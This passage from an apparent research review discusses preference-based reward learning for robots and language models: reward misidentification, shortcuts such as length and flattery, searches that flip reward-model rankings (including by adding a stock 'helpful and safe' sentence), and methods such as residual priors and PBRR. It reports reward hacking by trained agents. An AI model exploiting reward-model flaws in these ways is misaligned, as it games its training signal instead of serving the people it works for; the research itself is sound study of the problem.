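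The ratio can also be exponentially larger for whole trajectories than for single steps. If the recorded policy takes the right action half the time at each of the 50 steps of the detour over the guard, the ratio is 2 for each step but $2^{50}$, about a million billion, for the whole detour.

Shorter clips ease the problem because a judge can directly compare lifting the hand with keeping it down. Zhan and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which people compare single actions. They need data covering only the situations the best policy visits, the actions it takes there and the alternatives. But they assume that people rate an action by the best outcome that could follow it. To do that here, a judge would need to know that lifting the hand eventually takes it over the guard, which a short clip does not show.

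The guarantee for whole trajectories also relies on a cautious method, one that judges each behavior by its worst-case value. If nobody has compared C, its worst-case value is low, so the method chooses B. The method avoids being misled by behavior outside the data, but it does not discover that C is better. Most systems that learn rewards for robots instead train the policy on their best estimate of the reward.

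### Why accuracy on held-out pairs misses the gap

Researchers usually check a reward model by holding out some of the answered queries and counting how often the model scores the judge's choice higher. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the answers for each of their reward models and used them to decide how strongly to limit overfitting. Such a test can reveal that a model has merely memorized its training pairs, but it reveals little about behavior missing from those pairs, because the held-out pairs come from the same policy and lack that behavior too.

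A reward model that orders A and B correctly but wrongly puts C last can still score well on test pairs drawn at random from the policy that follows the prior. With a judge that makes no mistakes and no pairs that show the same behavior twice, it gets 94% of the pairs right at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 strengthens the prior and raises the same model's score to 99.7%, because C almost never appears in the test. If A with B, A with C and B with C were equally common, the model would get 33%.

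A low average error doesn't reliably indicate a good policy either. The average weights each behavior by how often the old policy produced it, and further training changes those frequencies. In the fitted example above, the reward model predicts every comparison of A with B as well as possible. But the policy trained on it scores 0.76 points per attempt by the judge's values, while a policy trained on those values at the same temperature would score 2.65.

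The effect can be much larger when a network extrapolates. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated tasks in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. They took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced its actions with random ones at six rates from 0 to 100%. From 324 trajectories, they labeled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained new policies on it for a million steps, with three runs per task.

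| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the scores were 45 and 3.

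In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. On that side of the head, moving the spoon closer to the mouth also moves it toward the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward the direction of movement instead of the distance to the mouth, so a spoon behind the head scored higher than a spoon at the mouth. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high rewards in the recordings. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds far beyond any in the recordings.

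The recordings included a successful policy's best attempts, so they covered good behavior well, but they lacked the bad behavior that the reward model came to overrate. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee holds when the data covers a good policy, because their method handles all other behavior conservatively. Tien and colleagues instead trained on a single best estimate of the reward, as most practitioners do.

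More comparisons of the same kind helped feeding far more than scratching. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success at feeding went from 6% to 44% to 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. Larger networks did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the recorded states but less closely on the states the trained policy visited. When Tien and colleagues also penalized the policy for moving away from the recorded data, performance became even worse because the agent exploited the penalty.

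They chose the three tasks because the problem occurs there, so the results show how large the gap can be, not how common it is. On a fourth task, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs forward, the learned reward was roughly right with at least 7,140 pairs. They attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly.

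Christiano and colleagues had already met the problem in 2017, when they collected all their queries at the beginning of training. They ran each robot task five times with 700 computer-generated answers, and each Atari game three times with 5,500. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part could lead to bizarre behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless identical rallies. When queries continued throughout training, the same method taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour.

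New queries work well for correcting overrated behavior, because the agent keeps producing it until a judge sees it. They don't correct an underrated behavior such as C, because the agent avoids behavior with a low score and so gives judges no examples of it to compare.

### Shortcuts and the search for failures

Reward models that score language models' responses pick up similar accidental patterns. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls these patterns shortcuts. For example, in the training data people often prefer longer or more agreeable answers, so a reward model can predict many of their choices from length or flattery without assessing the content.

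Ye and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a test that uses subtle changes in content and style to expose shortcuts. Twelve existing reward models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, ranked 80% to 91% of the easy pairs correctly but only 35% to 53% of the hard ones. Nine of the twelve did worse on the hard pairs than the 50% expected from guessing. These models are small by today's standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger ones.

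To reduce the problem, Ye and colleagues measure known shortcuts and penalize the reward model when its scores correlate with them. They measure length with a simple count, for example, and flattery with another language model. The penalty brought the correlation with length, tone and flattery close to zero. The new model had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, at 71.0% against 70.1% for the runner-up. But it reached only 46.9% on the hard pairs, so removing the shortcuts researchers can name evidently leaves others in place.

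Researchers can search for responses that a particular reward model scores wrongly, without listing shortcuts in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that makes small changes in wording. A program finds the words that most affect a response's score and has GPT-4o rewrite only those words without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the reward model reverses its ranking. Adding a stock phrase can also be enough to reverse a ranking. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776, to July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The ranking flipped when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and a sentence calling the other one helpful and safe.

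In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate new responses with a language model trained to give answers people prefer. At each step, they choose among the model's most likely next words, favoring those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer that the reward model rates badly. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a model trained on flipped preferences and favor words that raise the score. They keep the responses that the reward model ranks incorrectly against the original pair, add them to the training data with the correct ranking, and train the reward model again.

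They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicted best, which increased the data by about a tenth. On average, the retrained models were less affected when another language model padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses, though they did slightly worse with changes in capitalization. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could be due to chance, but ordinary accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the retrained models.

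The search has its own limits. Pathmanathan and Huang use the model that wrote a response to infer whether it is good, instead of asking people, although they checked the quality of the search with two other language models. The program also considers only the most likely next words at each point, so it mostly finds failures close to what the starting model would already write.

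## When does a rough hand-written reward help a robot learn from comparisons?

A hand-written reward narrows the range of behaviors people see, but an agent without one may show them little worth comparing. In *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on what such a reward adds. They trained robot arms with and without one and found that even a crude hand-written reward usually sped up learning.

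### The residual method against PEBBLE

The residual method is PEBBLE with a prior added to the learned reward and without the warm-up phase. A full run lasts a million steps, and a program uses the benchmark's own reward to compare 10,000 pairs of 50-step clips. Cao and colleagues also trained an arm directly on that reward to see how well an agent could do with perfect information.

The study covers five Meta-World tasks, with five runs per method. Three of the priors are hand-written and use the distance from the hand to the object, the distance from the object to its goal, or the sum of both. The fourth is a reward that an algorithm inferred from 50 recorded demonstrations.

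The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over all of training, so a method that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level later.

| Task | No prior (PEBBLE) | Object to goal | Hand to object | Both distances | Demonstrations | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 71 | 76 | 87 | 88 | 74 | 91 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 28 | 32 | 49 | 49 | 41 | 80 |
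| Open a window | 84 | 90 | 88 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
| Unlock a door | 74 | 74 | 79 | 76 | 79 | 91 |
| Open a door | 65 | 78 | 80 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Average | 64 | 70 | 76 | 78 | 71 | 89 |

The uncertainty is about 5 to 8 points either way, so many of the differences within a row could be due to chance. The overall pattern is clearer, with every prior raising the average but none raising it to the level of the true reward.

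Adding a prior helped not only PEBBLE but also two later systems, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, the prior raised the arm's success rate at sweeping from 10% to about 20%, which is still poor.

### Getting the hand to the object

The distance from hand to object worked almost as well alone as both distances together, while the distance from object to goal helped much less. In the sweeping task, this is because the puck doesn't move until the hand touches it. A prior based on the puck's distance to the hole therefore gives every early attempt the same score and can't lead the arm to the puck. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good prior should reward whatever the robot has to do first.

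A harder version of the experiment gives the arm a camera image instead of exact positions. The hand-written formula can't track the puck there, so it uses the distance from the hand to the puck's starting position. Once the puck moves, this misleadingly rewards the hand for going back. An arm trained on such a prior alone almost never succeeded. With comparisons added, its success at sweeping averaged 45% over training, compared with 2% for PEBBLE. A prior that fails to describe the task can thus still help the arm learn it, as long as it produces clips of the hand near the puck, so that comparisons can correct what happens next.

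The comparisons were just as necessary in the door-unlocking task. With exact positions but no residual, none of the priors got the arm past 60% success, while the full method reached 100%. That gap is unusually large. On most of the other tasks with exact positions, the arm could learn directly from the sum of both distances. When Cao and colleagues set the prior to zero, the method did slightly worse than PEBBLE, which they attributed to the missing warm-up phase.

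The largest effect came in a test on a real Franka arm. The policies were trained in simulation, again with a program as the judge, and then each of three policies was run 20 times on the arm. For pushing and picking up a cube, the prior measured the distance from hand to cube. For reaching, it measured distance along only one of the three axes.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | With a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
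| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33% | 45% |
| | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

For reaching and pushing, the prior mainly sped up learning, and PEBBLE nearly caught up. For picking up the cube, PEBBLE never succeeded. Cao and colleagues don't report which behaviors the judge saw in that task, but PEBBLE's arm probably picked up the cube rarely or never, so the judge had no such clips to prefer. Leaving out the prior therefore doesn't ensure that the judge sees every relevant behavior, because a random policy is also very unlikely to produce some behaviors, including any that need several correct movements in a row.

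A hand-written reward helps fill gaps in the comparisons only if it leads the agent to the missing behavior. On other tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the residual method failed even with many comparisons, because the hand-written reward gave the agent too little guidance about what to try.

### Fewer answers and wrong answers

A prior matters more when the judge answers fewer queries. The next table shows final success on the button task when Cao and colleagues cut the number of answers from 10,000 to 5,000 or fewer.

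| Answers | No prior (PEBBLE) | Both distances | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94% | 97% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 97% | 46% |

With the two distances as a prior, 1,000 answers worked about as well as 5,000. A human judge would need about an hour to give them, instead of four to seven. This time saving is probably the best practical reason to write a prior.

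The demonstration prior did worse than no prior in all three rows, but on the sweeping task with 5,000 answers it reached 79% while PEBBLE reached 38%. This fits the explanation that the arm stays close to the demonstrated movements and explores less. Following the demonstrations helps with sweeping, where free exploration seldom succeeds, but can hurt on the button task, where free exploration usually succeeds. However, Cao and colleagues didn't measure how varied the attempts were, and they suggest another cause for the weak results with few answers. The demonstration prior may guide the arm so poorly that it depends more on the residual, which needs many answers to become accurate.

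With camera images, the demonstration prior gave the best results, but it came with a network already trained to interpret the images. When the other methods received the same network, the hand-written priors improved and overtook the demonstration prior.

A reward learned from demonstrations also works better as a separate, fixed term. In one comparison on the button task, retraining the demonstration reward network on the judge's answers led to 20% success, while leaving the same network unchanged and adding a residual led to 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of loss function between the two stages of training, which can alter the network abruptly.

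A prior gave much less protection against wrong answers. When the program flipped one answer in ten on the button task, average success over training fell from 88% to 33% with both distances as the prior, and from 71% to 18% for PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues conclude that the method cannot fully handle wrong answers, because the residual needs correct ones to adjust the prior.

Random errors did much less harm when they mostly affected close calls. In that test, the program chose each clip with its Bradley-Terry probability, so it rarely got an obvious pair wrong. The residual method averaged 86% and PEBBLE 75%. A flipped answer can reverse an obvious pair, which adds more to the loss. If the model scores one clip three points higher but the other is labeled the winner, that query adds about 3.05 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for the correct label.

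### A prior with the wrong sign

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the full distance prior, so it rewarded the arm for moving away from the object and keeping the object away from its goal. An arm trained on this prior alone learned nothing useful, but the residual method still reached 100% success. The reversed prior made up most of the reward for the first 30,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, after about 500 answers, the reward model ranked nearly all pairs the same way as the true reward, and the residual soon outweighed the prior.

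A reversed prior is unusually easy to repair, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that comparisons can repair a bad prior. The reversed prior contains the same information as the original, and the residual network receives its value as an input, so the network only has to learn that lower is better. It can learn this even from clips of the arm far from the object, because some of those clips show the hand closer than others, and the judge reliably prefers the closer ones.

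The network has no such rule to learn when the prior is wrong only in certain situations. In the guarded-button example, the distance prior gives −0.35 when the hand is 30 cm away on its way over the guard, and the same score when the hand is waving uselessly 30 cm off to the side. A correction that depends only on the prior's value has to treat both motions alike, so if the judge has seen the waving and disliked it, going over the guard gets a low score too. The network could use the hand's position to tell them apart, but nothing in its training would lead it to score the lift higher until the judge sees one.

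The repair also depends on the prior's scale. Distances in these tasks are fractions of a meter, so undoing the reversal takes only a small correction. In the button example, the reversed prior runs from 0 to 0.35, and a correction of −0.7 at the far end, well within the residual's cap of 1, restores the original. If the reversed prior's scores spanned more than 2 points, the cap would leave the two ends in the wrong order.

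In a further test on the door-unlocking task, the repair worked, but learning was slower with the reversed prior than with PEBBLE, so having no prior would have been better.

### What the judges could know

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge's answers came from the same reward that defines the task. In the real-arm tests, the true reward for pushing and picking up the cube includes a term for the distance from hand to cube, and the prior is that same distance. The other distance priors omit some of the judge's criteria but seldom conflict with them. Apart from the reversed prior, then, the study mostly tests incomplete priors, and it provides less evidence about priors that lead the robot away from the best behavior.

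The success rate has a similar limit. An arm that slams into the button and one that presses it gently both count as successful. If people would prefer the gentle press but the arm never tries one, neither the success rate nor the scripted judge's answers will change, because the benchmark's reward has no term for force. A robot can therefore score 100% without having learned anything about how people want the task done.

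A small experiment with human judges comes closer to real use. Cao and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the residual method on the window-opening task, where people answered 20 queries every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in all. The residual method did better, using the weaker of the two distance priors, the distance from the object to its goal. But the screen also showed each clip's total reward, and the judges could rely on it when they weren't sure which clip was better. Cao and colleagues defend this by noting that people did not simply follow the numbers, and they give examples in which most judges chose the clip with the lower total. Still, the answers were not independent of the benchmark's reward. The experiment shows that the method can learn from a few hundred human answers, but not whether it would learn a preference that the reward leaves out.

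### Newer ways to combine the two rewards

CoRe, the 2026 system of Ni and colleagues, replaces both the engineer and the human judge with AI models. GPT-4.1 mini writes the reward formula, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compares video clips to train the residual. Every 25,000 training steps in the Meta-World tasks, the system generates new candidate formulas and keeps the one that best matches the judge's answers so far. This can correct the guidance as the robot learns, but the selection does not favor a formula for rewarding behavior the judge has not yet seen.

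The experiments tested each part alone and both together, with three runs per task. These are the final success rates on four of the seven Meta-World tasks, followed by the average for all seven.

| Task | Written reward only | Learned reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | 9% | 100% |
| Turn a dial | 89% | 36% | 98% |
| Hammer a nail | 54% | 49% | 98% |
| Insert a peg | 88% | 36% | 100% |
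| Average of seven tasks | 83% | 59% | 99% |

The benchmark's own detailed reward also averaged 99%. CoRe used at most 500 answers per Meta-World task, while a similar system without a written reward used 5,000 and averaged 57%. On three other tasks with cloth, rope and water, the learned reward alone did better than the written one alone, because the behavior of soft materials is hard to capture in a formula. Combining the two rewards again worked better than using either alone.

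Ni and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in the Meta-World clips to keep the AI judge from misreading the scene. Two clips in which the arm never touches the button therefore look the same, so the judge has no basis for preferring one. This may explain why the learned reward achieved only 9% on the button task when used alone. Once the written reward brings the arm to the button, the clips show the button moving, which gives the judge something to compare.

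Because the arm is invisible, the judge also can't compare clips by the arm's path, though it can tell whether the hammer's head or its handle strikes the nail. It is instructed to favor the clip whose last frame looks more like a picture of the finished task. If a robot had to move an object away from its goal first to get around an obstacle, this judge would penalize the first half of the right solution, just as a distance prior would. Even by its own standard of progress, it picked the correct clip in only 52% of comparisons, the wrong one in 15%, and neither in the rest.

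Using a stronger model for one reward did not make up for leaving out the other. On the hammering task, success with the written reward alone rose from 54.0% to 54.7% when GPT-5.4 wrote the formula. Success with the learned reward alone rose from 49% to 63% when a newer Gemini model was the judge. Both remained far below the 98% that the original, cheaper models achieved with the two rewards combined. On a real robot arm, the combined system hammered the nail in 80% of 20 attempts, while the best alternative managed 35%.

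Human answers helped Nayak and colleagues' obstacle-avoiding robot less reliably. Adding a reward learned from 350 comparisons to the designed reward raised success from 67.5% to 77.5%. But a reward trained only on which clip people preferred gave 65% to 67%, no better than the designed reward alone. Success improved when people also gave reasons for their choices, such as a safer distance from obstacles, or when the training penalized large and jumpy rewards. The penalty alone gave the highest success rate, 82%. Three people who compared the robots' routes without knowing which method produced them also favored these versions over the one trained on preferences alone.

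The comparison clips in that study came from trained policies and planning programs that could already navigate, so people compared better and worse ways of driving to the goal and did not have to teach the robot to get there. Most of that teaching came from the designed reward, which gave a large bonus for arriving and large penalties for collisions. This avoids early clips of an untrained robot moving aimlessly, but the learned reward depends on the range of routes that the existing policies and planners take.

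Some robots can learn without a designed reward. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles using only a language model's comparisons. The model judged speed, stability and smoothness separately, and training on 500 pairs of trajectories matched or beat training on an expert's ten-term reward. Asking for separate judgments made the answers more accurate. The model ranked 88% of pairs correctly for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness, but only 63% when it gave one overall verdict.

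An earlier system, LAPP, normally adds a reward learned from a language model's preferences to an engineered reward. When Chen and colleagues removed the engineered reward, the robot failed to learn to walk. LAPP therefore needs the engineered reward, while another system on the same robot does not. This difference depends partly on how much information the judge's answers contain.

The task also matters, because an untrained walking robot probably already makes some attempts that are steadier than others, which a judge can rank, whereas an untrained arm may never pick up a cube. People also guide *MAPL* in other ways. Chen and colleagues chose the three criteria, told the judge how much to penalize stumbling and changes in body height, and set the weights of the three scores by hand.

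## When does it hide the right behavior, and which errors stay hidden?

Distance priors helped Cao and colleagues' robot arms because nearly every manipulation task involves moving the hand to the object. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the same residual method on four tasks where following the prior leads the agent to do something the judge dislikes. The method did poorly on them, even with thousands of answers. One of the tasks is small enough that we can trace what went wrong.

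### How correct answers kept an agent in one part of a grid

An agent moves around a grid for 100 steps, and nine of the squares hold tomatoes. Under the true reward, it earns something the first time it visits each tomato, so the best policy visits all nine. The prior rewards tomatoes the same way but also rewards standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes look watered although they aren't. An agent that maximizes the prior walks to the sprinkler and stays there.

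The residual method then went wrong step by step:

1. The first policy heads for the sprinkler. Three tomatoes lie along the way, and some attempts pass over more of them than others.
2. The judge compares pairs of these attempts and prefers the one with more tomatoes.
3. The residual learns to give those three squares a higher reward.
4. The next policy stays around them, because they now score higher than the rest of the grid. It never explores the top half, where other tomatoes are.
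5. The next pairs come from the same few squares, and the same thing happens again.

The judge made no mistakes. The prior was also right about the tomatoes in the top half, and it would have sent the agent there if it had not overrated the sprinkler. But the comparisons raised the rewards of the three nearby squares and barely lowered the sprinkler's. When both attempts in a pair end at the sprinkler, its reward appears in both totals and mostly cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

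Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the residual method worked for Cao and colleagues because their priors led the arm to make real progress on the task. In the grid, an agent that follows the prior gets three tomatoes and then no more.

When an agent learned its reward from comparisons alone, a different error appeared. After 1,800 answers, many of which favored the attempt with more tomatoes, its reward model rewarded every entry into a tomato square, not just the first. The agent found one tomato and stayed with it. Judges can at least see this mistake in the agent's behavior in the next round. Performance fell and recovered repeatedly as more answers came in.

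### Four tasks with misleading priors

The other three tasks use larger simulators. In each task, the agent also has a reference policy, which is safe but far from the best.

| Task | Flaw in the prior | What an agent trained on the prior does | Reference policy | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters three of the tomatoes | 361 |
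| Merging into traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few drives by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts low cost first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | Imitates governments' real strategies | 6,241 |

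A program answered all the queries, sampling each winner from the Bradley-Terry probabilities under the true reward. It compared whole attempts, except in the insulin task, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cut each 5,760-step attempt into thirds. They trained each method three times.

There are far more pairs than people could judge. Ding and colleagues' judges needed 10 to 20 seconds for a whole attempt, and at that rate one round of the pandemic task would take 17 to 35 hours. The pairs also cover less behavior than their number suggests. A method that uses two policies collects 79 attempts from each and compares every attempt from one with every attempt from the other, so the 6,241 pairs show only 158 attempts.

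Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which also adds a learned correction to the prior, but compares the current policy with the reference policy and uses a different loss. After two rounds of answers, PBRR was well ahead of every other method on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on the traffic task. It ended up better than the reference policy on all four. Some of the other methods eventually caught up, but their performance kept rising and falling, so a designer without access to the true reward would not know when to stop.

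Three training runs are few for results this variable, so six more were added later. With nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each other method in at least one round on every task except traffic. No other method was significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first answers. For three tasks, though, the additional runs covered fewer rounds than the original experiment.

It is unclear how much of PBRR's advantage over the residual method comes from having more behavior to compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in the main text that their version of the residual method chooses pairs only from the current policy's attempts, but they imply in an appendix that it could also choose attempts by the reference policy. Their other experiments suggest that access to reference behavior isn't the whole explanation. One variant of the residual method compared the current policy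 with the reference policy and also penalized the agent for straying from the reference policy, but it still did worse than PBRR.

### Lowering the loser instead of raising the winner

In each round of PBRR, the agent first trains on the prior plus the current correction. The program then collects equal numbers of attempts from the resulting policy and the reference policy, and the judge compares attempts from one policy with attempts from the other. Finally, a new network learns the correction from all the judge's answers so far.

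When a judge disagrees with the prior about a pair, a reward model can fix the ranking by raising the winner, lowering the loser, or doing some of each. The answers fit equally well in all three cases. PBRR's loss favors lowering the loser:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PBRR}}=\mathcal L(r_0+r')+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[r'(\tau^1)^2+r'(\tau^2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}r'(\tau^{\text{win}})^2$$

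Here $r'(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the prior already ranks as the judge did, and $D^-$ contains the rest. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second penalizes any correction to either trajectory when the prior was right. The third penalizes only corrections to the winner when the prior was wrong, so it doesn't stop the loser's score from falling. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 10 divided by the number of pairs in $D^+$, so the penalties fade as answers accumulate.

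This design assumes that the prior is mostly too generous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve an overly generous reward, as when an agent in a racing game circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race.

An example with three behaviors and new scores shows why it matters which score changes. The prior favors A, the reference policy does B, and the judge compares the two. B's true score is one point higher than A's, so the judge picks B 73% of the time.

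| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior score | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| True value to the judge | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fit that splits the correction equally | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Fit that lowers only A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both fits put B one point above A, so they predict the judge's answers equally well. An agent that always does the highest-scoring behavior chooses B after the first fit and C after the second. C is the best behavior, and its score was correct from the start. The equal split hides C by pushing B's score above C's, as the residual hid the top half of the grid by raising three squares near the sprinkler.

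Random exploration makes C less likely to stay hidden. With the equal split and the maximum-entropy formula, the agent still does C 26% of the time at temperature 1, so judges would soon see it, but at temperature 0.1 it does C only about once in 1,800 attempts.

When answers are noisy, PBRR's actual loss lies between these two fits. In the example, the judge picks A in 27% of the pairs. Those answers match the prior's ranking, so the second term discourages lowering A as well. If the reward model is a table and there are many answers, two thirds of the correction falls on A and one third on B. The scores become 1.67, 2.67 and 2.5, which puts B just ahead of C. If the judge always picked B, only A's score would fall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that PBRR got worse in the grid when they doubled the temperature of the judge's answers, which makes errors more common, but a 10% increase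 made no difference.

Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary cross-entropy loss lowered performance and made it less stable on all four tasks. In the grid, the reference policy visits three tomatoes far from the sprinkler, and early in training the judge usually prefers its attempts. The ordinary loss therefore raised the reward along the reference policy's route. The agent began to follow that route and stopped exploring the right-hand side of the grid, where there were more tomatoes, so the reference policy's attempts only moved the blind spot to another part of the grid.

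In the reverse experiment, the residual method used PBRR's loss but not its way of choosing pairs, and it still did worse than PBRR on every task except traffic. The loss can lower the sprinkler's score only if the judge compares the sprinkler with something else and prefers the alternative. Pairs of attempts by the same policy also seem less useful. When they made up half of each round, PBRR did worse in the early rounds of the grid and pandemic tasks, although it eventually did better on the pandemic task.

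The experiments give less support to lowering the loser's reward specifically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two penalties one at a time. On the grid and traffic tasks, PBRR did as well with either penalty alone. Removing the penalty on changing the winner's reward hurt more on the insulin task, while removing the penalty on changing correctly ranked pairs hurt more on the pandemic task. Keeping the correction small seems to matter in general, but which part to restrain depends on the task.

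### Why overrated behavior gets corrected more often

An agent repeats what scores high and avoids what scores low, so judges get more chances to correct overrated behavior than underrated behavior. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this pattern in people and organizations and called it the hot stove effect. Someone who has one bad experience with an option may never try it again, and so never learn that the experience was bad luck. Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative explanation for why people seem to avoid risk and resist change.

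The effect can occur even when the learner never gives up an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with an option whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, and otherwise just once more. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, because the ten new results outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 moves only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of the estimates are below zero.

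The learner in this example averages the results, but better statistics do not entirely remove the effect. Denrell proved that learners who follow Bayes' rule and choose sample sizes this way are right on average. But with normally distributed payoffs and beliefs, most of them still end up with an estimate below the average they expected at the start, and a minority with large overestimates balances them out.

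A judge's mistakes in preference learning can follow the same pattern. Suppose C appears in two early queries and loses both because the judge was careless. Its score drops, the agent does C less often, and fewer queries include C and could correct the score. Mistakes in C's favor make the agent do C more often, which leads to more queries that could correct them. Denrell's bias eventually disappears if the learner keeps sampling, but an agent with a low temperature may almost never do C again.

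In Denrell's examples, the learner sees what each try is worth, so trying an overrated option is enough to expose it. A comparison shows only which of two behaviors is better. In the equal-split fit above, the agent does B constantly, and B has a score of 3.25 but a true value of 1. If both clips in every pair show B, no answer can lower that score. The sprinkler stayed overrated for a similar reason, although the agent visited it in nearly every attempt. An overrated behavior gets corrected only when the judge sees it next to something better, which is why PBRR needs a reference policy.

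### What PBRR can still miss

A reference policy exposes bad behavior but does not necessarily lead to the best behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this with two small problems in which the agent makes a single choice among four actions. In both, the prior favors a bad action, the reference policy always takes a better one, and the judge makes no mistakes.

The first problem works like the example with A, B and C. The judge prefers the reference policy's action, so the bad action's score falls below that action's score. After this single comparison, the agent switches to the best action, which the prior had ranked second. A method that draws pairs of actions at random needs an average of $n/2$ comparisons before the overrated action comes up, where $n$ is the number of actions. With 1,000 actions, that is 500 comparisons instead of one. However, the proof assumes that the prior ranks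 the best action second.

The second problem breaks this assumption. If we add a fourth behavior, D, with a prior score of 1 and a true value of 4, the scores of A, B, C and D after the first comparison are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 1. The agent does C, and the judge prefers it to the reference policy's B. Since the prior also ranks C above B, the loss discourages any further change. The agent keeps doing C, so every query compares C with B and D never appears.

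With a table of scores and a judge who makes no mistakes, PBRR in effect works down the prior's ranking and stops at the first behavior that beats the reference policy. Any number of bad behaviors can rank at the top without changing the result, because each loses to the reference policy and is eliminated. PBRR therefore finds the best behavior only if the prior scores it higher than every other behavior that beats the reference policy.

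The search also depends on training finding the highest-scoring behavior. Training fails to do this at the guarded button. The distance prior already ranks the complete detour first there, so repairing its ranking would not help.

On larger tasks, underrated behavior did not stay hidden as completely as in the miniature problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the grid's prior to penalize visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR needed more answers than with the original prior but eventually came close to the best possible performance. They also tested a pandemic prior whose penalty for critical cases was 20 times too small, and a traffic prior with no reward for speed. PBRR repaired the traffic prior after one round.

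These results probably depend on how much different attempts overlap. An agent that crosses the grid to reach other tomatoes may move across a penalized one on the way, and the judge can then prefer that attempt. Each of the three tomatoes is also only one part of a long attempt. In the miniature problem, an agent that does D does nothing else, and no other behavior includes part of D. The detour over the guard is closer to D, because it works only if the arm completes many steps that each look bad on their own.

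Overlap may also explain why a poor reference policy did little harm. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a reference policy with random weights, performance stayed about the same. If PBRR stopped at the first behavior better than the reference policy, it should have stopped early here. They conclude that a reference policy is useful for the situations it covers, however well or badly it performs. The prior needs to contain some information, though. When they replaced the grid's prior with a random network, PBRR did not come close to the best performance.

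### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that PBRR does at least as well as the reference policy once its policy stops changing between rounds. The current policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so each of its trajectories ranks at least as high under that reward as any trajectory of the reference policy. The judge has compared all of these pairs, and the repaired reward's rankings match every answer. The judge must therefore also consider the current policy's trajectories at least as good.

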